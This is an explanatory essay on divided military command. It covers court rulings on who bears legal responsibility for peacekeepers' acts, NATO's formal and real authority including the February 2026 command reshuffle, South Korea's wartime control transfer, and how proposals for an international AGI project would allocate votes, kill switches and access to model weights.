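The power to discipline soldiers can also determine who is responsible when the act in question depends on that power. In 1994 UN lawyers concluded that states contributing peacekeepers had to enforce the treaty on trade in endangered species among their own troops, because those states had kept criminal jurisdiction over them. By the same reasoning, NATO could hardly be held responsible for a failure to prosecute a soldier from our brigade, since no NATO commander could prosecute him. But the power to punish soldiers does not make a government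 responsible for everything they do under foreign orders.

Troops who consult their own government before obeying a UN commander can also affect who is legally responsible for their conduct. In Somalia in the early 1990s, several contingents in a UN force kept consulting their capitals before carrying out the force commander's orders. The International Law Commission thinks it would be difficult to attribute their conduct to the UN. It also cites a Brussels court's ruling on Rwanda, where the commander of the Belgian contingent abandoned a camp sheltering refugees in April 1994. The court found that he made this decision under Belgium's authority, although he was serving in a UN mission.

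These articles are influential but not binding. According to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, the UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2011 but did not turn them into a treaty. The Commission warned that it had little practice to draw on. The UN does not apply the test to every force. It treats peacekeepers under its own command as part of the UN and accepts responsibility for them in principle, without asking who controlled each act. It takes no such responsibility for forces that the Security Council only authorises, including those in most NATO operations with a UN mandate.

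Four cases show how judges have dealt with divided command.

| Case | Troops | Who directed them | Whose act it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behrami and Saramati (2007) | NATO-led force in Kosovo | NATO commanders | The UN's |
| Al-Jedda (2011) | British troops in Iraq | An American and British command | The United Kingdom's |
| Nuhanović (2013) | Dutch peacekeepers in Bosnia | The UN, with the Dutch government closely involved | The Netherlands', and possibly also the UN's |
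| Jaloud (2014) | Dutch troops in Iraq | A British divisional commander | The Netherlands' |

### Kosovo: Behrami and Saramati

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither the UN nor NATO has joined, so the Court cannot hear a complaint about an act attributed solely to one of them.

The European Court of Human Rights considered this question in *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), which dealt with two complaints from Kosovo. Kempees sets out the facts in *'Hard power' and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2019). In March 2000 some boys found unexploded parts of cluster bombs that NATO aircraft had dropped the year before. One exploded, killing one of Agim Behrami's sons and maiming another. The family complained that French troops, who led the NATO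 force in that area, had known about the bombs but had not marked or defused them.

In June 2001, Kosovo's Supreme Court allowed an appeal by Ruzhdi Saramati, a murder suspect, and he was released. The next month, the Norwegian commander of the NATO-led Kosovo Force (KFOR) ordered him detained again, and the commander's French successor kept him in detention. Saramati complained that they had held him without any judicial process.

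The Court resolved the Behrami complaint without deciding who was responsible for the French troops. It found that clearing the bombs was the job of the UN's interim administration in Kosovo, which was part of the UN.

KFOR, however, detained Saramati. The judges traced the chain of command from the Security Council through NATO and SACEUR to the KFOR commander. They accepted that NATO had effective command of the relevant operational matters and that contributing states kept authority over discipline. But they found that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. They considered this decisive and attributed the detention to the UN.

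The Court also gave a policy reason. The Security Council relies on states to volunteer troops for its missions. The Court thought that judges who examined what those troops did would interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace and add conditions that were not in the Council's resolution. It applied this reasoning even to voluntary acts, such as a government's decision to send soldiers.

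Most legal commentators thought the decision was wrong. The International Law Commission replied that operational control should matter more than ultimate control, because ultimate control "hardly implies a role in the act in question". In June 2008 the UN Secretary-General likewise limited the UN's responsibility in Kosovo to the extent of its effective operational control.

Marko Milanović and Tatjana Papić made one of the fullest criticisms in *As Bad as It Gets* (2009). They argued that the decision contradicted the established rules of responsibility and was equally hard to defend on policy grounds. In their view, the Court was avoiding the harder questions of how far the Convention applies abroad and what happens when it conflicts with a Security Council resolution.

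Under the Commission's test, it would have been more natural to hold NATO responsible than the UN, because NATO's commander had ordered the detention. That alone would not have helped Saramati, since the Court cannot hear complaints against NATO either. He would also have had to show that the detention was an act of France or Norway.

The legal case for the Court's approach starts from the idea that the Security Council delegates its own powers when it authorises a force. According to *Things Could Only Get Better* (Messineo, 2011), the Court implicitly adopted this theory from a 1999 book by the lawyer Danesh Sarooshi. Sarooshi argued that a body that delegates its powers must keep overall control of how others use them, so the resulting acts are its own, no matter who gives the operational orders.

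Messineo objects that this confuses what should happen with what does happen, because the Council may have a duty to supervise a force and still fail to do so. He adds that for about sixty years the UN has distinguished forces it runs from forces it only authorises.

The policy argument is stronger than the legal one, because a government might well send fewer troops if it risked lawsuits over orders from another country's general. Kosovo was also unusual, because the UN was governing the territory while KFOR provided security. But neither point shows that anyone at the UN had a part in detaining Saramati, and the decision left him without a ruling on whether his detention was lawful.

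### Iraq: Al-Jedda

Britain held Hilal Al-Jedda, who had both Iraqi and British nationality, in a prison it ran in Basra from October 2004 to December 2007, without charge or trial. American or British forces in Iraq could detain people they considered a threat to security, and he was held on that ground. The Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq, as it had authorised KFOR, so the British government argued that the UN was legally responsible for his detention, as it had been for Saramati's.

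The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected that argument in December 2007. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, said the UN had not sent the coalition to Iraq and did not command the troops who held Al-Jedda. Lord Rodger disagreed. He thought judges should compare the two forces at the time of the detentions, when both had a UN mandate, and that the UN had no more control over one detention than over the other.

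In July 2011 the European Court sided with Lord Bingham. The United States and Britain had set up the command structure at the time of the invasion, and the later UN resolutions had not changed it. The Americans reported to the Security Council, but this gave the UN no control over the force. UN officials had repeatedly protested against detention without trial. The Court found that the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control, so it did not have to choose between the two tests. It held that Britain had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty and awarded him €25,000 in compensation.

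Lawyers disagree about whether the judgment corrected the Kosovo decision. Kempees says it did not, because the coalition was already in Iraq when the Security Council authorised it, whereas KFOR entered Kosovo under a UN resolution. But NATO had fought its earlier air war over Kosovo without a UN mandate. Messineo thinks the two rulings cannot be reconciled.

Kempees describes the Court's reasoning accurately, but Messineo has the better argument about control. How a force entered a country is weak evidence of who decided to detain a particular man a year or more later. The Court did not overrule its earlier decision, though, so a government could still rely on it in a case that closely resembled Kosovo.

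### Srebrenica: Nuhanović and dual attribution

If the villager's detention is legally attributable to NATO, it may also be attributable to the brigade's country, which lawyers call *dual attribution*. The Court hinted at this in Al-Jedda's case when it said that UN authorisation had not made the soldiers' acts attributable to the UN or, "more importantly", stopped them from being attributable to the countries that contributed the troops.

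Messineo explains that international law often attributes the same act to more than one party. A single detention can be the act of an individual, two states and an organisation. He treats Article 7 as an exception. If a state has really put its troops at an organisation's disposal and no longer controls them, their acts are attributed to the organisation alone. If the state still controls them, the organisation's responsibility does not remove the state's.

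The International Law Commission is less clear. In its general comments on attribution, it says that dual attribution may be rare but cannot be ruled out. But in discussing Article 7, it says that control determines which entity the conduct belongs to, which suggests that the conduct belongs to only one.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted dual attribution in September 2013. The case concerned Dutchbat, a Dutch battalion in the UN force in Bosnia. After Bosnian Serb forces took the enclave of Srebrenica in July 1995, Dutchbat made three Bosnian Muslim men leave its base, and they were killed. Two were the father and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter at the base.

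A lower court had ruled in 2008 that Dutchbat's acts were strictly the UN's. It would have decided differently if the Dutch government had told the battalion to ignore or defy UN orders, but it found too little evidence of that. The appeal court looked instead at who had effective control over the evictions, and in 2011 it held the Netherlands responsible. The Supreme Court agreed, noting that the government in The Hague had been closely involved in evacuating Dutchbat and the refugees, and could have prevented the evictions if it had known of them in time. The Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the evictions were also the UN's acts.

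Goddard regards the power to prevent an act as the key to the judgment. If so, a government that can veto orders or bring its soldiers home would nearly always have effective control. But the Dutch government had also taken part in the evacuation, so the judgment does not show that an unused veto would have been enough.

A later ruling supports the narrower reading. In July 2019, the same court decided a case brought by relatives known as the Mothers of Srebrenica. It held the Netherlands responsible only for what Dutchbat did from late on 11 July 1995, when the government had become involved in the evacuation, even though the Netherlands had full command of the battalion before then.

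### An Iraqi checkpoint: Jaloud

The Netherlands was also the defendant in the case that dealt most directly with full command. Its troops in south-eastern Iraq served under the operational control of a British officer. According to Rooney (2015), in *The Relationship between Jurisdiction and Attribution after Jaloud v. Netherlands*, a Dutch lieutenant arrived with a patrol after gunmen in a car shot at a checkpoint guarded by Iraqi forces. When a second car approached at speed and hit a barrel, the lieutenant opened fire. Azhar Sabah Jaloud, who was in the car, died. It was unclear whether the Iraqi guards had also fired.

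Jaloud's father complained that the Dutch authorities had not investigated the death properly. The Dutch government replied that a British officer had operational control of its troops and that Iraqis ran the checkpoint. In November 2014 the European Court rejected both arguments. The judges relied on a 2003 letter in which Dutch ministers told parliament that the Netherlands would keep full command of its contingent. Each contributing country had also kept the right to set its own rules on the use of force. The Dutch troops were therefore not under any other state's exclusive direction, even if they took daily orders from foreign commanders.

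The Court found the investigation into the shooting inadequate because the authorities had withheld important information from the judges who reviewed the case, given the lieutenant a chance to agree on a story with other witnesses before questioning him, and lost bullet fragments from Jaloud's body. It did not hold that the shooting itself was unlawful.

It is less clear which legal question the Court used full command to decide. The Court discussed it mainly under *jurisdiction* (whether the Netherlands owed Jaloud any duties under the Convention) and dealt with attribution in a few lines. Rooney argues that the judges used a test of attribution to decide jurisdiction, but Milanović thinks they kept the two apart. Two judges called attribution a "non-issue" in the case.

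The judgment also has limited relevance to NATO operations because the Dutch troops were serving under another state. A court applying Article 7 to troops under NATO would ask whether NATO had effective control, which is easier to show than exclusive control.

### What follows for a government that keeps full command?

A government that lends soldiers to another state will probably remain legally responsible for what they do. Goddard finds it hard to imagine a realistic case in which the government would give up enough control to avoid that responsibility. If the soldiers follow both the other state's orders and their own government's instructions, both states may be responsible for their acts.

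Legal responsibility is less certain when NATO borrows the forces. Suppose the general ordered the villager's detention and the brigade's government knew nothing about it. The government could argue that NATO had effective control, and the Dutch ruling of 2019 suggests that retaining full command might not be enough to defeat that argument. The government's case would be much weaker if its own rules had authorised the detention, or if its red-card holder had reviewed the order and allowed it. It would have almost no case if it had told the brigade to keep the villager after the general ordered his release.

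A government may have to investigate an act it did not control. In September 2009 a German colonel serving with the NATO-led force in Afghanistan called in American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that insurgents had seized near Kunduz. The strike killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, who complained that Germany had failed to investigate properly.

In *Hanan v. Germany* (February 2021), the European Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike. One reason was that the contributing countries had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over their troops, so the Afghan authorities could not prosecute the colonel. The Court found that Germany had fulfilled this duty, and added that having the duty did not make the strike Germany's act.

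Goddard advises governments to assume, in all but the clearest cases, that they may be held responsible for what their forces do. That risk gives them a legal reason for caveats and red cards. But a government that checks every target and approves every raid also creates evidence that it was in control. It could weaken that evidence by giving up its veto and no longer issuing instructions, but it would then be unable to stop an unlawful act for which a court might still hold it responsible.

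## Who decides in practice when one member is far stronger?

Judges deciding who controlled a detention or a shooting look beyond the document that transferred authority. Economists have studied a similar gap between formal and actual control inside companies, where the person entitled to decide often approves whatever somebody else proposes. Two of their ideas help explain why the United States has far more influence than Luxembourg over what NATO does, even though both have the same veto in the North Atlantic Council.

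### Residual control

No contract covers everything that might happen. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who orders copies of a book from a printer, then learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract does not mention a second run, so the printer decides whether to do it because it owns the press. The contract gave the publisher a *specific right* to the first run and left the printer with residual control over everything else.

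Full command resembles residual control. Suppose our brigade's government has granted NATO OPCON for patrols in the northern province. A river there floods, and the NATO general wants the brigade to spend a month rebuilding bridges. The transfer document does not mention this, so the government decides. The government also has more control than the printer, because it can bring its soldiers home in the middle of patrols it agreed to, while a court can hold the printer to the run he promised.

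Residual control also gives its holder bargaining power. The printer can refuse the second run unless the publisher pays a high price. Grossman and Hart assume that the two will reach a deal, since both understand the situation and bargaining costs them nothing. The damage occurs earlier, when each side decides how much to invest in the relationship. A publisher who expects to pay a lot for reprints may spend less on promoting the book.

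This reasoning is an argument for leaving full command with governments. A government that gave NATO the final say over its army would have less reason to pay for a good one, because somebody else could decide how to use it. The reasoning also applies to equipment that only one ally has. If a European government designs its forces around American satellites, Washington can decide later whether and on what terms to supply the images. Bargaining is difficult for allies at war, so they may also fail to agree on operations that would have benefited them all.

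### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. A superior can have formal authority without real authority if her subordinate knows much more than she does. She may overrule him, but if she cannot tell whether his proposal is good, she usually does better to approve it than to choose an alternative blindly.

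In their model, the two can carry out one of several projects or none. Each tries to find out what the projects would bring. If the superior succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If both fail they do nothing, because some of the projects would turn out very badly. Suppose that the superior is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%:

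- the superior decides in 20% of cases;
- the subordinate in effect decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases;
- neither is informed in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases, and nothing happens.

The right to decide affects the outcome only when both are informed, which is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If the superior gave that right to the subordinate, and both stayed as well informed as before, the subordinate's share of decisions would rise from 72% to 90% and the superior's would fall from 20% to 2%.

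The superior has good reason to approve proposals she has not checked. If the subordinate's favourite project is worth, on average, 70% as much to her as her own favourite, approving his proposals gets her 0.2 + (0.72 × 0.7), or about 70% of the best possible result. Rejecting everything she had not checked would get her 20%.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Each person learns everything or nothing, and one person's success does not affect the other's. The superior loses nothing by overruling the subordinate, and she always gains something from his favourite project. The example also treats the 20% and the 90% as fixed, but in the full model people choose how hard to investigate. A superior who checks more will discourage her subordinate from investigating, because she will replace his choice more often.

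In NATO, each government has formal authority over its own forces, and a NATO commander proposes how to use them. The commander might want a small country's jets to bomb a building based on evidence from American satellites and drones. The country's red-card holder can refuse, but if he can check only one target in five himself, he will approve many of the others based on American analysis.

A strike that kills civilians could harm a weaker member's government far more than a missed target would, so it may be sensible for that government to refuse strikes it cannot check. A caveat also protects the weaker member, because a written ban on certain targets works even when nobody in the capital can judge the particular case.

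Nobody seems to have measured how often allied governments can check what NATO proposes. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that a subordinate may not propose what he expects his superior to reject. A year with few red cards could therefore mean that governments agreed with the commander, that they could not judge his proposals, or that he had stopped asking, as Hillier did when he used other countries' troops in place of the Canadian battalion.

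Aghion and Tirole also expect real authority to move to the subordinate when a decision is urgent or the superior has too much to supervise. The effect of having several superiors is less clear. Superiors who want the same thing may each leave the checking to the others, but if they disagree, each has more reason to investigate and one of them is more likely to use a veto. In NATO, which has 32 members, a small government might reasonably leave the study of a complicated plan to a larger one it trusts.

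### SACEUR's two posts

SACEUR traditionally also leads US European Command (EUCOM), which is responsible for American forces in Europe. The arrangement dates from 1952. According to EUCOM's *History of Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)*, Eisenhower wanted a deputy to run the American side and consult him only on fundamental policy and critical problems. In May of that year, the Joint Staff in Washington approved the idea. Matthew Ridgway, who succeeded Eisenhower as SACEUR a week later, agreed to hold both posts.

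The general answers to NATO's Military Committee as SACEUR, and to the US defence secretary and the President as head of European Command. He therefore knows which American forces are available before he asks for them, and he can advise Washington on whether to send them. The Bulwark's *The Supreme Allied Commander Must Be an American* argues that holding both posts lets him bring American military power directly into NATO operations in a crisis. He still cannot commit that power on his own. Clark held both posts in 1999, and Washington withheld the helicopters he wanted at Pristina.

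European allies depend on the United States for much of what a large war would require. Ruiz Palmer and Simón list intelligence and surveillance, air and missile defence, long-range strike, space and cyber capabilities, transport and supply, and advanced communications. Intelligence gives the United States real authority, because its allies must often rely on an American account of what the enemy is doing. Owning transport aircraft and communications networks also gives it bargaining power, because it can refuse to provide them. Even if the Council approved an operation unanimously, it might be unable to move the troops without American aircraft.

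The other members have some bargaining power too, since American forces in Europe need their bases, ports and airspace. Each member has an equal veto in the Council, whereas one proposal for a joint AI project would give the United States the largest share of the votes. But a veto stops only NATO itself from acting. The United States can often carry out an operation that an ally has blocked, either alone or with a few partners, which most other members could not do.

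Some American officials have considered giving up the SACEUR post. In November 2025 the US ambassador to NATO, Matt Whitaker, hoped that a German might hold it one day, according to the Washington Examiner's *NATO reshuffles top leadership spots but US retains top military post*. Congress has been less willing. The German Marshall Fund's *The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a bill that requires the head of European Command to remain SACEUR. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version was less strict, according to the committee's summary, and would let the United States give up the post after the defence secretary had assessed the effects and certified to Congress that the change was in the national interest.

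### The February 2026 agreement

On 6 February 2026 the allies agreed to put European officers in charge of all three joint force commands. The United States will keep the SACEUR post and lead all three *component commands*, one each for land, air and sea forces. The table compares the leadership before the agreement with what NATO announced.

| Headquarters | Responsibility | Led before by | To be led by |
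|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE (SACEUR) | All NATO operations | United States | United States |
| Joint Force Command Norfolk | North Atlantic and High North | United States | United Kingdom |
| Joint Force Command Naples | Mediterranean and Black Sea | United States | Italy |
| Joint Force Command Brunssum | Baltic and central Europe | A European ally | Germany and Poland in turn |
| Allied Maritime Command | Sea forces | A European ally | United States |
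| Allied Land Command | Land forces | United States | United States |
| Allied Air Command | Air forces | United States | United States |

American officers will therefore lead four of these seven headquarters, down from five. NATO is making the changes over several years, as the current commanders finish their terms. On 24 September, General Nick Perry became the first British officer to command Norfolk (NATO, 2026).

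A joint force commander directs the land, sea and air campaign in his region under SACEUR, but he no longer has his own land, sea and air headquarters. Ruiz Palmer and Simón explain that NATO abolished these in 2012 and made the three component commands report directly to SACEUR. An Italian general at Naples could plan a campaign in the Mediterranean, but he would need the American-led air command to carry out much of it. SACEUR could name him the supported commander, which would let him give the air command general direction. If he and the British general at Norfolk wanted the same tanker aircraft, SACEUR would have to choose between them.

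Ruiz Palmer and Simón published their analysis a month before the agreement. They too wanted Europeans to lead the joint force commands, but in stages, as European forces became able to do more of the fighting. They warned that handing out posts faster than this could weaken NATO's command structure and leave Europeans in senior jobs without real control of the forces they needed. They also proposed giving the joint force commands subordinate headquarters again: three multinational army headquarters, three combined air forces and two standing fleets. NATO's February announcement contained none of these.

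In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, Andrea and Mauro Gilli call the agreement the most important political change in a series of recent reforms. They ask whether European-led headquarters have the staff, authority and access to capabilities that their responsibilities require, and propose further changes in stages. They also describe an old tension between letting allies concentrate on the nearest threats and expecting them to help one another anywhere. The new appointments could increase that tension, because Poland will share command of the region that includes its border with Russia, and Italy will command in the Mediterranean.

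The European commanders may still gain more real authority than the list of posts suggests. SACEUR now has nine major headquarters directly under him, up from four during the Cold War, so by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning he cannot examine each one's proposals as closely. A general at Brunssum who knows the Baltic defence plans better than the staff at SHAPE could expect SACEUR to approve most of what he suggests. The general would then have more influence over the forces already in his region, but he would still depend on Washington for satellites and long-range missiles.

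### South Korea's wartime control

A NATO government can order its brigade home, but South Korea, which is outside NATO, has found it much harder to take back authority over its forces as a whole. It placed them under American command in 1950, during the Korean War, and regained peacetime control in 1994. In a war, they would still come under the operational control of the Combined Forces Command, a joint headquarters led by an American general. The two governments have been negotiating over wartime control since the 2000s.

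In 2007 South Korea and the United States agreed to dissolve the Combined Forces Command, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026). A South Korean command would have led the defence, with a separate American command supporting it. They planned to transfer operational control in 2012, but in 2010 a new South Korean government asked for a delay, so Washington was not solely responsible for the slow progress. In 2015 the allies adopted a plan that made the transfer depend on meeting certain conditions. In 2018 they decided to keep the combined command after the transfer, under a South Korean general with an American deputy.

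Bahk (2026), in *Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec*, gives the three conditions:

- South Korea must have the military capabilities to lead the combined defence;
- the allies must be able to counter North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles;
- the security environment must be suitable for a stable transfer.

The allies are also testing, in three stages, whether the future command could carry out its wartime missions under a South Korean general. Bahk (2026), in *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks*, reported that they completed the second-stage assessment during their 2026 summer exercise but had not certified the result by the end of October.

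By then the United States and South Korea were arguing over the standards for transferring operational control. General Xavier Brunson, who commands both US forces in Korea and the Combined Forces Command, said in October that conditions had changed and that "we have new standards which we have to uphold", citing North Korea's recent missile launches. American officials reportedly doubted whether the allies still met some requirements they had judged complete a year earlier. Chung Binna, a South Korean defence ministry spokesperson, replied that the transfer would never happen if the requirements kept changing, though she called this her personal opinion. Bahk (2026), in *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay*, reports that South Korea wanted the transfer by 2028, while Brunson mentioned early 2029.

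Brunson's military argument was reasonable, because a command that could have handled North Korea's missiles in 2015 might not be able to handle those of 2026. Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, said the agreement allowed the allies to consider such changes. But it leaves them to decide how much change matters, and a phrase like "suitable for a stable transfer" could justify either a transfer or a delay. The American general stays in charge until both governments agree that South Korea has met the conditions, so the United States can delay the transfer without rejecting it. In October the Pentagon again described the process as conditions-based, according to The Korea Herald's *Pentagon reaffirms conditions-based OPCON transition to S. Korea amid debate over timing* (2026).

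South Korea could try to take control without American agreement. Kim Byung-joo, a lawmaker from the governing party, urged the government to declare its intention to do so if the talks failed. Defence Minister Kang Shin-chul said the government could consider various options but preferred a transfer through consultation and mutual trust. His caution is understandable, because South Korea would risk damaging relations with the ally it relies on to help defend its own territory, whereas a European government that withdraws a brigade from Kosovo loses some goodwill.

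In early December 2026 the two governments were exchanging views on *parallel commands*, in which each would command its own forces. This would resemble the 2007 plan. It would also avoid placing American troops under an ally's general, which reportedly makes Washington uncomfortable. But the allies would lose their single wartime commander and would have to coordinate two headquarters in a war that might begin with little warning.

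On 7 December the South Korean defence ministry denied that South Korea and the United States had settled on this structure, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided* (2026). The two countries had not set a year for the transfer either, and had postponed their annual defence meeting until early 2027. Congress might also require the US defence secretary to certify that any change in wartime control is in the American national interest before it takes effect, as the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in its 2027 defence bill.

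Shin also questioned whether South Korea was expanding its surveillance and reconnaissance quickly enough. If it took over wartime control while still depending on American intelligence, a South Korean general would have the right to choose targets but would often need American officers to tell him where the missiles were.

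## How do proposals for a joint AI project divide authority?

No group of states has yet built an advanced AI system together, but researchers have proposed several ways to do it, one of which includes voting shares and a draft treaty. A government thinking of joining would need to know who chooses the alignment target, what the country with the data centres can do alone, how a member can leave, and who gives the AI its daily tasks.

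### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought named the plan after Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. Forethought defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

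Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

The founders would pay for the project in proportion to their shares. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

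Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These include setting the alignment target, releasing the model weights, and deploying a model. The draft treaty also lists choosing the company to develop the AI and amending the treaty as major decisions.

Forethought gives the United States a majority because it doubts that Washington would accept less, and because the most likely alternative is an AI that the United States dominates anyway. It describes the plan as work in progress. *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, expresses growing doubts in its footnotes about whether an international project is desirable at all.

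### Counting the votes

If every share carries a vote, the United States, with 52%, wins every ordinary vote alone. It can also block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%. To pass a major decision, it needs 66.7%, or another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders together have 15 points, so all nine reach 67%, a third of a point above the threshold.

The eight hold just under 1.9 points each on average, so if one of average size voted no, the founders would need votes from outside their group. New Zealand might be the exception. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to their economies, it would get perhaps 0.2%, and the others could win the vote without it. It might not have a seat on the project's board either, since the board is open only to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

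Once other countries own shares, the United States could seek the votes it lacks from them. The second test, that six of the nine founders must agree, would then matter more, because the United States would still need five of the other eight founders however many votes it collected elsewhere. Any four founders can block a major decision, and the other eight cannot pass anything without the United States.

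Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, which changes how votes add up. Forethought does not specify whether companies' shares still count towards the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold. It is also unclear whether countries outside the project could vote with their part of the 10% reserve. The draft treaty would give them a fraction of the profits but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

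If shares without votes still count towards the total, allies gain power. Suppose companies buy the whole 23% and the reserve does not vote. Only the founders' 67 points are left to reach a threshold of 66.7, so any founder with more than a third of a point has a veto. If shares without votes drop out of the total, the United States gains power instead:

| Shares that carry votes | Total points | US share of the votes | Extra points the US needs for two thirds |
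|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| The founders' and the reserve | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' and the 23% on sale, all bought by countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States holds 52 points, so it has at least two thirds of the votes by itself whenever 78 or fewer points carry votes. It might also be able to influence how many points carry votes. Neither of Forethought's lists of major decisions includes the timing of share sales, so the United States could perhaps use its ordinary majority to decide when to sell.

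The requirement for six founders would protect the allies in all these cases, but Forethought left it out of the draft treaty, which requires only two thirds of the vote share. If companies bought all the shares on sale and those shares were excluded from the total, the United States could by itself change the alignment target and then amend the treaty. Forethought can hardly have intended this, because it wants "meaningful constraints on US power" in the most important decisions. An ally negotiating such a treaty should care more about restoring the six-founder requirement than about gaining a slightly larger share of the votes.

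### Kill switches and divided weights

Forethought worries that the United States might ignore the voting rules and seize full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. It therefore proposes putting half of the computing power in other founding countries and giving the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches that shut the data centres down.

Forethought does not explain whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one founder could, New Zealand could stop the entire project, whereas a NATO member's red card normally withholds only that member's own forces. Forethought concedes in its footnotes that the United States might well refuse. It also mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own. This resembles the European Air Transport Command, whose members can take back their own aircraft, except that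 destroying chips is irreversible.

The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a share of the decryption key, so that decrypting the weights would require six of the nine to agree. Forethought suggests using *Shamir's secret sharing*. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows a different point elsewhere on the line. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and so the secret. For a six-of-nine rule, the project would hide the key in a polynomial curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

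Unlike the voting rules, this arrangement treats all founders alike. Six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, although they could never outvote it. The United States and four allies could not decrypt them, even with more than two thirds of the votes. It is harder to say whether such locks would hold once somebody had decrypted the weights to run the AI.

### Three other plans

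*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some computing power that cannot keep up with the leaders on their own. The lead drafter and other co-authors work at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. He mainly discusses a version based in the United States.

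| Plan | Daily tasks | Alignment target | Power of the host country | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States | Two thirds of votes and of founders | Half the computing power is in the US | No withdrawal clause |
| Bridge powers' project | Appointed managers, and probably licence holders | Left to the founders | Divided among a few sites | Left to the founders |
| US-led partnership | The US government, users and licence holders | The US government, after consultation | The US houses and guards the computers | At any time |
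| Open global investment | The company and its customers | The company, within the host's rules | Can block development, deployment and sales | By selling shares |

### Who chooses the alignment target?

Under Forethought's plan, the members set limits on the AI's *constitution*, the document that describes how it should behave. One limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A constitution, like a contract, cannot cover every case. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says the most obvious solution is to give the project's governing board ultimate authority when the constitution is unclear or somebody wants to change it. The board would then have residual control over the AI's behaviour.

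Changing the constitution's limits is a major decision, but interpreting them is not on either of Forethought's lists. Suppose the constitution forbids the AI to favour one member over another, and an American company wants the AI's help to outbid a German one. If the board treats this as a question of interpretation, the American majority can settle it. The lists are not exhaustive, so Germany could argue that this is a major decision, but nobody outside the board would have clear authority to rule on that.

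Abecassis and colleagues warn that a country that relies on foreign AI also imports the values its developers chose. Their proposed project would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because France, India and South Korea might want different values in a shared model. Abecassis and colleagues propose no method for choosing among those values and leave governance decisions largely to the founders.

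In Belfield's partnership, the US government would probably make such decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. But the partnership might transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could *fine-tune* the model (train it further for particular uses). This could give a Dutch agency more influence over its copy than any vote would. Belfield wants inspectors to stop licence holders from copying the model or training dangerous abilities into it. He does not discuss whether licence holders should also have to preserve the original alignment target.

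Bostrom does not assign the choice to anyone, so it would presumably fall to the company's directors, subject to the host government's rules. Other governments could influence the directors by buying shares, but how much would depend heavily on the class of share. In his example, class A shares carry one vote, class B ten and class C a thousand. If one investor owned 1% of the company in class C shares and everyone else owned class A, that investor would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the rest, or 91% of the total. Bostrom would let anyone buy class A shares but might reserve class C for "key parties", whom he does not name.

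### What could the host country do, and how could others leave?

The United States would have the strongest position under Belfield's plan, because all the partnership's large data centres would be on its territory and protected by its security services. Belfield considers formal votes for allies unlikely, since they could cause deadlock or allow the United States to be outvoted. He compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States has first access to the advanced capabilities.

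The allies would rely on what the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit*. They could negotiate terms before joining, object to decisions and withdraw at any time. Belfield thinks the threat of withdrawal has some force, because the project would need Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chips, but he doubts how credible it is, since East Asian allies depend on American protection against China. The threat would also weaken with time, because a partner could delay the project by leaving before it bought its chips, but once training was over the finished AI would already be in an American data centre.

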